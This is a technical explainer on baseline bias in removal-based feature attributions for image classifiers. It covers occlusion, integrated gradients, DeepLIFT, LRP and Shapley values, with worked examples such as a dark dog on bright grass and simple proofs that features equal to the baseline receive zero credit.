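# Baseline-value bias in removal-based feature explanations: why setting features to black favours bright pixels

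## Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the input

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each number, also called an attribution or credit, represents how much one part of the input, a feature, raised or lowered the output. The features may be pixels or square patches in a photograph, columns of a table in a patient's record, or words in a film review. For images, people usually view the credits as a heatmap. If a classifier has labelled a photograph "dog", the map should be bright wherever the evidence for "dog" lay.

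Many methods assign credit to a feature by removing it and recording how the model's output changes. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, however, so these methods usually overwrite it with a fixed value, called the baseline value, such as black for a pixel. This substitution causes baseline bias. Overwriting a feature whose value is already near the baseline value hardly changes it, so the feature tends to get little credit even where the model relies on it. With black as the baseline value, for example, an explanation of the prediction "dog" can leave out a dark dog.

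### What a credit measures

Removing an input measures how much it contributes to a prediction, which can differ from how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in that input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that forecasts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare these slopes and pick the second investment. Explaining where the forecast capital comes from also requires the amounts invested. With 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the forecast 115,000 dollars, so it ranks higher by contribution despite its lower slope. Ancona and colleagues call answers about slopes local attributions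 and answers about contributions global attributions.

Measuring a feature's contribution by removing it always involves a comparison. The forecast would be 105,000 dollars lower if the person had put nothing into the low-yield investment. This example seems unproblematic because zero is an obvious value for an absent investment.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect this reasoning to the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. The method compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance and attributes any difference in outcome to that circumstance. They count 26 published explanation methods that rest on it, including several of the most widely used. The simplest is occlusion, which overwrites one feature at a time and credits it with the resulting fall in the output. In an early version, Matthew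 Zeiler and Rob Fergus treated the area under a grey patch as the feature, moved the patch across an image, and plotted the probability of the correct class against the patch's position. Credit can be negative, since covering a misleading part of an image may raise the score of the correct class.

### Why a pixel cannot simply be left out

A trained network performs fixed arithmetic on a fixed number of inputs, so a pixel cannot simply be left out. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, is an example. Its preprocessing crops each image to 224 by 224 pixels, according to the *resnet50* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a common neural network library. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the products. Skipping one pixel's products gives the same sum as setting that pixel's values to zero.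 Cropping doesn't help either, because it produces a smaller picture, and the explanation needs a picture of the same size with some pixels missing.

One could train a new network without the feature. Covert and colleagues list several methods that do this, the most thorough of which trains a separate model for every subset of features. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets, so this is infeasible for images. The predictions for the reduced inputs also come from different models than the one being explained. Another option is to overwrite random features with zeros during training, so that the network learns to treat zero as a sign of missing data. An ordinary image classifier has had no such training, so it processes a blacked-out patch as it would a patch of something black.

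So researchers usually imitate a feature's absence by filling in a baseline value. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, contrast this with cooperative game theory, from which several attribution methods take their formulas. In a cooperative game, a player can simply be left out of a coalition, but a neural network has no equivalent for its inputs. Their example is a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A modeller may enter zero to mean "not known", but the model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a real reading of zero would be fatal. More generally, Ancona and colleagues note that the baseline has to come from the range of legal inputs, so any placeholder is also a value that a real feature might take. This conflict is common when black is the baseline for images, because photographs often contain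 black pixels.

### Notation

Let $f$ be the model, a function that turns an input into one number. For a classifier this is usually the score of a single class, such as "dog". The input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$. The baseline $x'$ is a second input of the same shape, and its entry $x'_i$ is the baseline value of feature $i$. For any set $A$ of features, $x_{\setminus A}$ stands for the input with the features in $A$ overwritten and the rest left alone:

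$$(x_{\setminus A})_i = \begin{cases} x'_i & \text{if } i \in A, \\ x_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If $A$ contains only feature $i$, we write $x_{\setminus A}$ as $x_{\setminus i}$. Removing the features in $A$ changes the output by $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus A})$. In the investment example, $x$ is (100,000, 1,000), $x'$ is (0, 0), and $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1})$ is 105,000.

Overwriting every feature turns $x$ into the baseline $x'$. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that most methods with additive credits aim to divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features. The baseline therefore determines both the total credit and each feature's share.

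A colour pixel has three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In experiments with colour images, Ancona and colleagues overwrite all three at once and report one credit for the pixel.

### Three choices behind a removal method

Covert and colleagues show that three choices determine a removal-based explanation completely: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the measurements. Any option for one can go with any option for the others. Occlusion, which sets a feature to zero, measures the prediction and removes features singly, has a close relative along each of the three lines:

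| Method | How it removes features | What it measures | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | writes zero | the prediction | removes one feature at a time |
| PredDiff | averages over plausible values | the prediction | removes one feature at a time |
| CXPlain | writes zero | the error against the true label | removes one feature at a time |
| RISE | writes zero | the prediction | averages the output over random subsets that keep the feature |

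Some methods measure how removing features changes the model's average error over a whole dataset, so the credit they assign to each feature describes the model in general rather than a single prediction.

Summaries differ mostly in how many combinations of features they consider. Occlusion needs one altered input per feature. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory and the most popular summary in Covert and colleagues' catalogue, averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added. An exact calculation without shortcuts has to cover all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, so in practice programs estimate the value by sampling.

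Baseline bias comes from the choice of how to remove features. If $x_i$ already equals $x'_i$, then $x_{\setminus i}$ and $x$ are the same input, so any measure of the model's output will be the same for both. Integrated gradients, a method outside the 26, is also subject to this bias because someone has to choose its baseline $x'$. It moves the whole input gradually from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up the model's slopes along the way, rather than switching features off one by one.

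### What zero looks like

Papers and programs often specify the baseline as "zero". The colour this represents depends on how the software scales the pixels before they enter the network.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, zero is black. Many image classifiers use a different scale, based on ImageNet, the large photograph collection they were trained on. The preprocessing for ResNet-50 starts with values between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean from each colour channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). A pixel is then zero in all three channels when it has the mean colour, a slightly warm mid-grey. Black is well below zero, at about −2.12 in the red channel, which is (0 − 0.485) / 0.229.

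Ancona and colleagues scaled pixels from −1 to 1 in their image experiments, so zero was mid-grey. The background of their handwritten digits was −1 and the pen stroke was 1, so a zero baseline was equally far from both.

| Pixel scale | Black | Zero | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | black | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | −1 | mid-grey | 1 |
| ImageNet normalisation (red, green, blue) | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 | average colour | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 |

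Setting pixels to zero can produce a black patch in one experiment and a grey one in another, depending on how the pixels are scaled. This may be why descriptions of occlusion vary. Covert and colleagues classify occlusion as setting features to zero, while Ancona and colleagues describe the original experiment as using a grey patch. Both descriptions are correct if zero represented grey on that network's scale. Results for a "zero baseline" therefore apply to black only if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, or if the experimenters applied the zeros before normalising.

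Even the average colour is less exact than its three decimals suggest. According to an older version of PyTorch's *torchvision.models* page, the means came from a subset of the ImageNet training images, and nobody now knows which one.

### The baselines in common use

Five replacements for image pixels come up again and again.

- Black sets the pixel to the lowest brightness.
- Grey sets it to a value in the middle of the range; Covert and colleagues give grey pixels as their example of a default that the user picks.
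- The mean colour is the dataset's average in each channel, which is what zero amounts to after ImageNet normalisation.
- Blur replaces the pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.
- Noise replaces it with a random value, which may come from anywhere in the allowed range or from a bell curve around the pixel's own value.

Black, grey and the mean colour are the same for every picture, but a blurred baseline is computed from the picture itself, so $x'$ changes with $x$. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, allow for this by treating the baseline as a function of the image and of the pixels to remove. Under Covert and colleagues' stricter definition, a method has removed a feature only if the result no longer depends on the feature's original value. Blur fails this test because a blurred pixel still depends partly on its original value, and something as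 large and smooth as a mountain remains almost intact. Noise centred on the pixel's own value fails for the same reason, but noise drawn from the full range of pixel values passes.

More elaborate methods average the output over many replacement values from real data, or use a generative model to fill in plausible content. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists both alongside zeros, means and random noise. Inputs other than images need other replacements. To remove a word from a film review, Ancona and colleagues set to zero the whole list of numbers that represents the word inside the network.

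Despite this variety, zero remains the usual choice. Picard and colleagues call it the most used baseline, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which compares twelve baselines, keeps zero as its default. Habit is part of the reason, but Ancona and colleagues also give a technical one. Each layer of a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple function to the result. If the constants are all zero and the functions map zero to zero, an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero for every class, so the network starts with no evidence for any of them. Real networks have nonzero constants, but their output for an all-zero input is often still near zero. Ancona and colleagues conclude that zero is a reasonable choice "although arbitrary". Their argument concerns the input as a whole, and it supports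 whichever colour has the value zero on the network's input scale, which is black only under some conventions.

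## Why using black for "missing" favours bright pixels

The example of a dark dog left out of its own explanation comes from Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*. They trace the omission to the size of the change that removal makes: overwriting a value far from the baseline is a large change, and a large change is "likely" to alter the output. For a single pixel in a photograph, the argument runs like this:

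1. The method removes a pixel by overwriting it with black.
2. This moves a bright pixel a long way and a dark pixel hardly at all. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel at 0.8 moves by 0.8 and a pixel at 0.05 moves by 0.05.
3. A larger move is likelier to change the model's output.
4. The pixel's credit is the change in the output.

Bright pixels therefore tend to get more credit than dark ones.

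Almost all of this describes the method and would be true of any model. Only the claim that larger changes to a pixel's value are more likely to change the output depends on how the model responds to brightness. The conclusion relies on that claim, except in one special case.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) described this special case three years before the dog example was published. It discusses heatmaps that multiply each pixel's value by the model's slope at that pixel, and gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If the software codes black as 0, the product is zero everywhere on the ball, so the heatmap never highlights it. The dog is only nearly black, so it often disappears from the heatmap, but not always.

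### Zero credit and low credit

These are two forms of baseline bias, and the exact form applies to the ball. If $x_i = x'_i$, then $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) = 0$ for every model $f$. Removing other features at the same time doesn't change this. For any set $A$, overwriting both $A$ and $i$ gives the same input as overwriting only $A$, so the difference is zero for each set and the average over many sets is also zero. Hsieh and colleagues prove versions of this result for several named methods, including integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value.

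The graded form of the claim, which covers the dog, is that features near the baseline value tend to get less credit than features far from it. This is a tendency across pixels, pictures and models, and a particular model can be an exception.

The exact form of the bias applies to any constant baseline, not only black. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) makes the general point that such a baseline makes its own value unimportant "by definition". *Memory Wrap* (2021) describes the reverse of the black ball example. It used a white baseline to explain a classifier of house-number photographs, because white is a common background in that collection. White digits on a black background then got credit along their edges but not inside the strokes. Some methods also have a baseline that nobody chose deliberately. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients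 and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) examines a method whose last step multiplies the map by the input, which suppresses whichever colour has the value zero. It finds that dark areas stay unhighlighted even when they matter a great deal to the classification.

Pixels that are already black can carry evidence. When handwritten digits are drawn in white on black, a 7 is recognizable partly because the area to the left of its downstroke is empty. Filling in the upper part of that area would make it look like a 9. Hsieh and colleagues looked for the pixels where small, deliberately chosen changes most easily switch a classifier's prediction from 7 to 9, and found them in this black area. Setting those pixels to black doesn't change them, so a black baseline gives them no credit.

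Photographs are less clear-cut because a colour pixel equals the baseline only if its red, green and blue values all do, and a dark coat in ordinary light will usually contain many values slightly above zero. A typical case is the killer whale in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which the network labels correctly even though the integrated-gradients map doesn't highlight its black parts. The exact form explains this for any pixels at precisely zero. For the rest, either the graded form explains it or the network really does make little use of them.

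### A dark dog on bright grass

A small invented model shows how much the baseline can matter. Let $d$ be the brightness of the dog and $g$ the brightness of the grass around it, both between 0 and 1, and let the score for "dog" be

$$f = 3(1 - d) + g.$$

The score rises as the dog gets darker and as the grass gets brighter, but it is three times as sensitive to the dog. Slopes of opposite sign are realistic. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative slope, so brightening the ball would lower its score.

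In the photograph to be explained, the dog has brightness $d = 0.05$ and the grass $g = 0.8$, so $f = 2.85 + 0.8 = 3.65$. Occlusion with a black baseline sets $d$ to 0, which raises the score to 3.80, so the dog's credit is 3.65 − 3.80 = −0.15. Setting $g$ to 0 lowers the score to 2.85, so the grass gets 0.80. Grey and white baselines give different answers:

| Baseline value | Dog's credit | Grass's credit | Sum of credits | Score of the all-baseline picture |
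|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.15 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Grey (0.5) | 1.35 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 2 |
| White (1) | 2.85 | −0.20 | 2.65 | 1 |

The ranking changes between rows even though the model and the photograph stay the same. With black, the grass appears to be the reason for the prediction and the dog appears to count slightly against it, because overwriting a very dark dog with black makes it even darker. With white, the dog gets all the positive credit and the grass counts slightly against the prediction. For a general baseline value $b$, the credits are $3(b - 0.05)$ for the dog and $0.8 - b$ for the grass, which are equal at $b = 0.2375$. Any darker baseline puts the grass first, so a dark grey would mislead as black does. If the dog were perfectly black, its credit under the black baseline would be exactly zero.

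The last column shows where the evidence for the dog went. This model gives an all-black picture a score of 3, because its formula counts such a picture as containing a perfectly dark dog. That 3 is the baseline's own output and isn't credited to any feature, so the features share only the remaining 0.65. The function can also be written as $3 - 3d + g$, where the dog subtracts 0.15 from a constant, which matches its credit under the black baseline. The credit of −0.15 is therefore correct as a comparison with black, but whether it is also an error depends on what the reader wanted to know.

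Ancona and colleagues argue for a zero baseline because the output for an all-zero input is often near zero. That argument would not apply to this model. If its all-black score had been near zero, the dog's darkness could have contributed only in combination with something else in the picture, such as a bright background, and not through a standalone term like $3(1 - d)$.

The flip also occurs with methods other than occlusion. The baseline Shapley value and integrated gradients give the same credits as the table, because the dog and the grass contribute separate terms to the score, with no interaction between them.

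### Distance caps the credit but does not set it

The dog-and-grass model responds to brightness in straight lines, which makes the effect of distance as simple as it can be. In general, the credit from occlusion is a product of two factors:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \bar{s}_i,$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the model's average slope in feature $i$ as that feature moves from $x'_i$ to $x_i$ and everything else stays put. An average slope can't be steeper than the steepest slope along the way. Writing $L_i$ for the size of that steepest slope gives a cap:

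$$|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})| \le L_i \, |x_i - x'_i|.$$

At distance zero the cap is zero, which gives the exact form again for models with finite slopes. Close to the baseline the cap is low. In the example, the dog's credit under a black baseline equals its cap, 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. To match the grass's credit of 0.80 in size, the score's slope in the dog's brightness would have to be 16, because the grass is 16 times as far from black.

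Sarpong and Commey object to this product because, with a zero baseline, credit conflates "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". A heatmap shows only the product, so a reader can't tell a dark pixel with a steep slope from a bright one with a gentle slope.

The cap is tighter for some models than for others. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels in an image have much higher slopes than the average, and that a pixel's slope can change markedly between two pictures that look identical to a person. A very dark pixel can therefore get sizeable credit if the output is steep just above black. Decision trees have no finite cap. A tree that splits at brightness 0.03 can change its output completely when a pixel moves from 0.05 to 0. The exact form still holds for such a model, but being close to black no longer guarantees low credit.

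At the other end of the scale the cap is much less informative. It allows a bright pixel to get a lot of credit without requiring it. Consider a model that detects one shade of dark grey in a single pixel:

$$f = \max(0,\ 1 - 5\,|x - 0.2|).$$

The output is 1 at brightness 0.2, falls to 0 on either side, and stays at 0 for everything brighter than 0.4. A black baseline also gives an output of 0, so each pixel's credit is simply its own output:

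| Pixel's brightness | Distance from black | Cap on credit | Actual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The pixel at 0.2 gets full credit and the white pixel gets none, the opposite of what the graded form predicts. A network with only three standard units can compute this response, and a classifier might learn something similar for an animal with a characteristic dark-grey coat.

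The graded form can also fail when features interact. Suppose the score is the product of two pixels, $f = x_1 x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.05$ and $x_2 = 0.8$. Setting either pixel to black lowers the score from 0.04 to 0, so both pixels get the same credit. The dark pixel is a sixteenth as far from black as the bright one, but the score's slope with respect to it is sixteen times as steep because its value is multiplied by the bright pixel's.

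The bright pixel's advantage therefore depends on how the average slope changes with distance from black. If the slope is the same for the pixels at 0.8 and 0.05, as in a linear model with equal weights, the bright pixel gets 16 times the credit. If the slope varies haphazardly between positive and negative from one shade to the next, the changes in output partly cancel. The typical change then grows with the square root of the distance, as in a random walk, and the bright pixel gets about four times the credit. If the output rises quickly and then levels off, all pixels beyond the rise get the same credit.

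Trained networks show something like that last pattern when the whole picture changes at once. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots a network's output as an image brightens evenly from black to its normal appearance. The score for the correct class rises early and then flattens, so a very dim copy of the picture scores about as well as the original. This doesn't show how the output responds to one pixel while the others stay at full brightness, but it is a reason to doubt that a pixel's credit keeps growing as its value gets further from black.

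If we know nothing about how a model responds, it is reasonable to assume by default that larger changes to a pixel are more likely to change the output. This assumption may not hold if the output is systematically more sensitive to changes in dark pixels than in bright ones, as it might be in a model that has learned to detect dark dogs.

### Blacking out whole patches

Most of the reasoning so far treats a feature as a single brightness value. But occlusion often removes a patch of many pixels, so the pattern inside it matters as well as its brightness.

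If a photo shows a uniformly black dog standing on snow, a patch entirely inside the dog is already black, so blacking it out changes nothing and the patch gets zero credit. Blacking out the whole dog along its outline also changes nothing, and the classifier can still use the silhouette. A square patch across the dog's edge contains some snow. Blacking out this patch changes only the snow, but that distorts the silhouette and may well lower the score. The heatmap would then show credit around the dog's edge and none in the middle, much as *Memory Wrap* reports for white digits under a white baseline.

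Blacking out an object can also leave its outline visible. If a mid-grey dog on the same snow is blacked out along its outline, each of its pixels changes by 0.5, a large change, but a dog-shaped black area remains. A classifier that relies on outlines might give nearly the same score as before. A white baseline would make either dog vanish into the snow.

Most dark coats have some texture, however, and blacking out a patch removes that texture. Suppose part of the model responds to contrast between two neighbouring pixels with brightness $p$ and $q$, through the term $125(p - q)^2$. In dark fur with $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.10$, this term equals 125 × 0.0064 = 0.8. Blacking out both pixels brings it to 0, so the patch gets a credit of 0.8, as much as the bright grass got earlier, although neither pixel is more than 0.10 from black. Patch occlusion doesn't favour brightness for this term, since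 a bright patch with the same contrast, at 0.82 and 0.90, also gets 0.8, and a smooth bright patch with both pixels at 0.8 gets 0.

With the same model, removing one pixel at a time gives a very different result. Blacking out only $p$ in the dark fur raises the contrast term from 0.8 to 1.25, for a credit of −0.45. Blacking out only $p$ in the bright fur puts a black dot beside a nearly white pixel, which raises the term to 101.25, for a credit of −100.45. The quadratic formula exaggerates the jump, but in general a black dot makes a stronger edge in a bright area than in a dark one. A contrast-sensitive model can therefore show strong baseline bias for single pixels and none for whole patches.

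### The Taylor-expansion account

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, reach the same diagnosis by another route. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a polynomial built from its slope, its curvature and higher derivatives at that point. They expand the model around the input $x$ and use the polynomial to estimate the output at the baseline. With $\Delta_i = x'_i - x_i$ for the move that feature $i$ makes, the expansion up to second order is

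$$f(x') - f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\Delta_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\Delta_i \Delta_j.$$

The first two sums contain each feature's individual effects, and the last contains the interactions between pairs. Attribution assigns each term in the first two sums to its own feature, and it should assign each interaction only to the two features in the pair. Credit is the fall in output when features are removed, so it has the opposite sign from the change written here.

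When only one feature is occluded, every other $\Delta$ is zero, so only that feature's own terms remain. In the dog example, the slope is −3 and there is no curvature. With a black baseline, $\Delta$ is −0.05, so the output rises by 0.15 and the credit is −0.15, as in the table. With a white baseline, $\Delta$ is 0.95 and the credit is 2.85.

Every term that belongs to a feature contains that feature's $\Delta$ as a factor. If $\Delta_i$ is zero, the feature gets no credit, and if it is small, the terms are small unless the derivatives are large. Deng and colleagues conclude that a constant baseline may overestimate features whose values are far from it and underestimate features whose values are close to it, even important ones. In their example, pixel values range from 0 to 255 and the baseline is black. White pixels are about 255 away from the baseline and black pixels about 0 away, so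 the methods will highlight white pixels and neglect black ones, even where black pixels make up the object. Deng and colleagues use "may" in the general claim but "will" in the example. "Will" is justified for pixels that are exactly black, but for nearly black pixels it also requires assuming that the derivatives aren't large enough to offset the small $\Delta$.

As visual evidence, Deng and colleagues show a photograph of a corgi with white and darker fur. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gave much more credit to the white areas than to the black ones, which they attribute to the differences in $\Delta$. The picture fits that explanation, but by itself it can't rule out that the network relied more on the white fur.

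The expansion also explains why removing a patch differs from removing single pixels. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) prove in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that the credit for an occluded patch includes all the interactions among the pixels inside it, while the credit for a single occluded pixel includes none. In the dark fur, removing the two pixels separately gives credits of −0.45 and 0.75, which add up to 0.30. Removing them together gives 0.80. The extra 0.50 is the interaction term, which reflects the texture that exists only between the pixels.

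But a local polynomial can be a poor approximation at a distant baseline. At brightness 0.3, the dark-grey detector has an output of 0.5 and a slope of −5. Extending that slope to black predicts an output of 2 and so a credit of −1.5, but the true output at black is 0 and the true credit is 0.5. The predicted credit has the wrong sign because the response has a kink between black and the pixel's brightness, where it stops rising and starts falling. Standard networks have many such kinks, and strictly speaking the expansion doesn't apply to them, so Deng and colleagues use smooth versions as a stand-in.

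In their 2020 paper, Deng and colleagues also used an average normalised squared difference to compare each method's original credits with those from the second-order formula, on three small models trained on handwritten digits. For single-pixel occlusion, the difference was 0 on a quadratic model, 0.05 per cent on a simple layered network and 13 per cent on a convolutional network, the type commonly used for images. For integrated gradients on the convolutional network, it was 40 per cent. They attributed the differences to stopping at second order, since the polynomial also approximated the convolutional network's output worst. The formula is therefore better for explaining why credit depends on distance than for predicting how much credit a pixel will get.

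Deng and colleagues propose that an unbiased baseline should make the distances $\Delta_i$ similar for all features, which follows from the algebra. Shifting every value by the same amount would literally meet this standard. Moving both the dog and the grass up by 0.1 gives credits of 0.3 and −0.1, in the same three-to-one proportion as their slopes. Distance no longer affects the ranking, but the credits now measure the model's sensitivity rather than how much each part contributed. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge a practical drawback, that such a shift usually doesn't change the model's output.

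## How the common explanation methods inherit the bias

Most of the common methods inherit baseline bias in one of two ways. Some multiply a slope by the feature's distance from the baseline. Others replace the feature with its baseline value and measure how the output changes. Either way, a feature that already equals its baseline value gets zero credit. RISE and the image version of LIME also replace parts of the image, but their averaging and choice of fill change which features get too little credit.

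### Methods that multiply by the distance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which gives feature $i$ the credit

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The variable $\alpha$ controls the blend of baseline and picture. At $\alpha = 0$ the input is the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original picture, and in between, with a black baseline, it is a dimmed copy. A program computes the slope of the network's output with respect to each feature at 20 to 300 such blends, averages the slopes, and multiplies each average by the feature's difference from its baseline value. The resulting credits add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition because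 the network's output there is close to zero, so the credits can be read as shares of the output for the original picture.

The bias comes from the multiplication. A black pixel may have a steep average slope, meaning the network responds strongly to it, but the factor in front of the integral is zero, so the pixel scores zero in the heatmap.

Gradient times input is the cheaper relative. It takes one slope, at the picture itself, and multiplies it by the pixel's value:

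$$\phi_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × input was first proposed as a way to sharpen heatmaps, according to Ancona and colleagues. It has an implicit baseline of zero, because it multiplies the model's slope for each input by $x_i$, the input's distance from zero. The colour this penalises depends on how the software scales the pixels. After ImageNet normalisation, black pixels have values of about −2, so their slopes are multiplied by about −2 rather than by zero.

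Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. A unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs plus a constant and applies a simple function $\sigma$ to the total. LRP starts with the output's value as the "relevance" to be shared out, and each unit passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its total. Let $a_j$ be the value of unit $j$, $w_{kj}$ the weight from $j$ to a unit $k$ in the next layer, and $z_k$ the total at $k$, constant included. In the version known as ε-LRP, unit $j$ receives

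$$r_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{kj}\, a_j}{z_k + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\; r_k,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. At the bottom layer $a_j$ is the pixel's value. A pixel at zero contributed nothing to any total, so it receives nothing.

Ancona and colleagues show that the backward pass reduces to multiplying the pixel's value by a modified slope, in which $\sigma(z)/z$ replaces the slope of $\sigma$ at every unit. Most image networks use ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. With ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 for positive totals and 0 for negative ones, so ε-LRP is gradient times input, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. Sarpong and Commey state this equivalence for networks without additive constants. Ancona and colleagues' version also covers networks with constants, because it assigns part of the relevance to the constants.

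DeepLIFT shares out changes instead of values. It runs the network on the picture and again on a baseline that the user picks, often zero, and records every unit both times. The quantity to share is $f(x) - f(x')$, and the backward rule becomes

$$r_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{kj}\,(a_j - a'_j)}{z_k - z'_k}\; r_k,$$

with primes marking the values from the baseline run. A pixel with the same value in both runs has $a_j - a'_j = 0$ and drops out at the last step. Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT's credits very close to those of integrated gradients, at a fraction of the cost, except in networks that multiply features together.

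All four methods are products of the same kind:

| Method | Distance factor | Slope factor $K_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | $x_i - x'_i$ | average slope on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ |
| DeepLIFT | $x_i - x'_i$ | slope rebuilt from each unit's change between two runs |
| Gradient times input | $x_i$ | slope at $x$ |
| ε-LRP | $x_i$ | slope at $x$, with $\sigma(z)/z$ at each unit |

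### Theorem A.1 and its proof

Hsieh and colleagues state the exact form of the bias for this whole family.

**Theorem A.1.** Suppose a method's credits have the form $\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\, K_i(f, x, x')$ for some function $K$. If $x_i = x'_i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.

*Proof.* The first factor is zero, and zero times any finite number is zero.

The proof is trivial. The important result is the corollary that integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT all have this form, and the table above gives most of the argument for it. The word "finite" needs care because DeepLIFT's ratio is zero divided by zero when a unit's total is the same in both runs. A program then has to substitute another value, such as the ordinary slope.

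The theorem also doesn't cover features *near* the baseline. The sigmoid function equals one half at zero, so the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ becomes very large when the total $z$ is close to zero. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then concentrates its credit on a few features and stops giving meaningful maps. A nearly black pixel could receive a large credit in such a network, even though an exactly black one still gets zero.

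Would a different route from baseline to picture help? Sundararajan and colleagues define a general class of path methods, which add up slopes along any smooth path from $x'$ to $x$. Along a path $\gamma$ that runs from $\gamma(0) = x'$ to $\gamma(1) = x$, the credit is

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

If the path only moves each feature towards its final value, a feature that starts at its final value never moves, so $d\gamma_i/d\alpha$ is zero along the whole path and the feature gets no credit. A path could give a black pixel credit against a black baseline only by brightening it and then darkening it again.

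### Occlusion and the baseline Shapley value

Occlusion replaces feature $i$ with its baseline value $x'_i$ and gives it the credit $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. This creates the bias because a feature already at $x'_i$ doesn't change when replaced, so it gets zero credit. As with integrated gradients, the credit equals the feature's distance from the baseline times an average slope. Occlusion holds the other features at their actual values, whereas integrated gradients moves all the features together.

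This can matter a good deal. Ancona and colleagues compared the two on a handwritten 0, with a mid-grey baseline. Integrated gradients gave high credit to the empty space in the middle of the digit and occlusion did not. Their explanation is that changing one background pixel there hardly affects the score, while changing many of them does. (The empty space could get credit at all only because the baseline was grey, not black like the background.)

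The baseline Shapley value considers the other features in every combination of present and absent. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

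The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so the sum is the feature's average effect over all orders.

**Theorem A.3.** If $x_i = x'_i$, the baseline Shapley value of feature $i$ is zero.

*Proof.* The two inputs in each bracket can differ only in entry $i$, which is $x_i$ in one and $x'_i$ in the other. Since $x_i = x'_i$, the inputs are identical, as in the previous section's argument about removing several features at once. Every bracket is therefore zero, and so is their weighted sum.

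This proof does not depend on the weights, so the result holds for any weighted average of the differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Occlusion gives all the weight to the difference where every other feature is present. The Banzhaf value, a formula game theorists developed for voting power, weights all the sets equally.

The result is a case of the dummy property, which Covert and colleagues list among the desirable properties of the Shapley value. Under this property, a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, so a feature that the model ignores rightly gets no credit. But a black pixel under a black baseline also adds nothing to any coalition, so it gets no credit either, even if turning it white would sharply change the model's output.

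### Where the methods agree and where they differ

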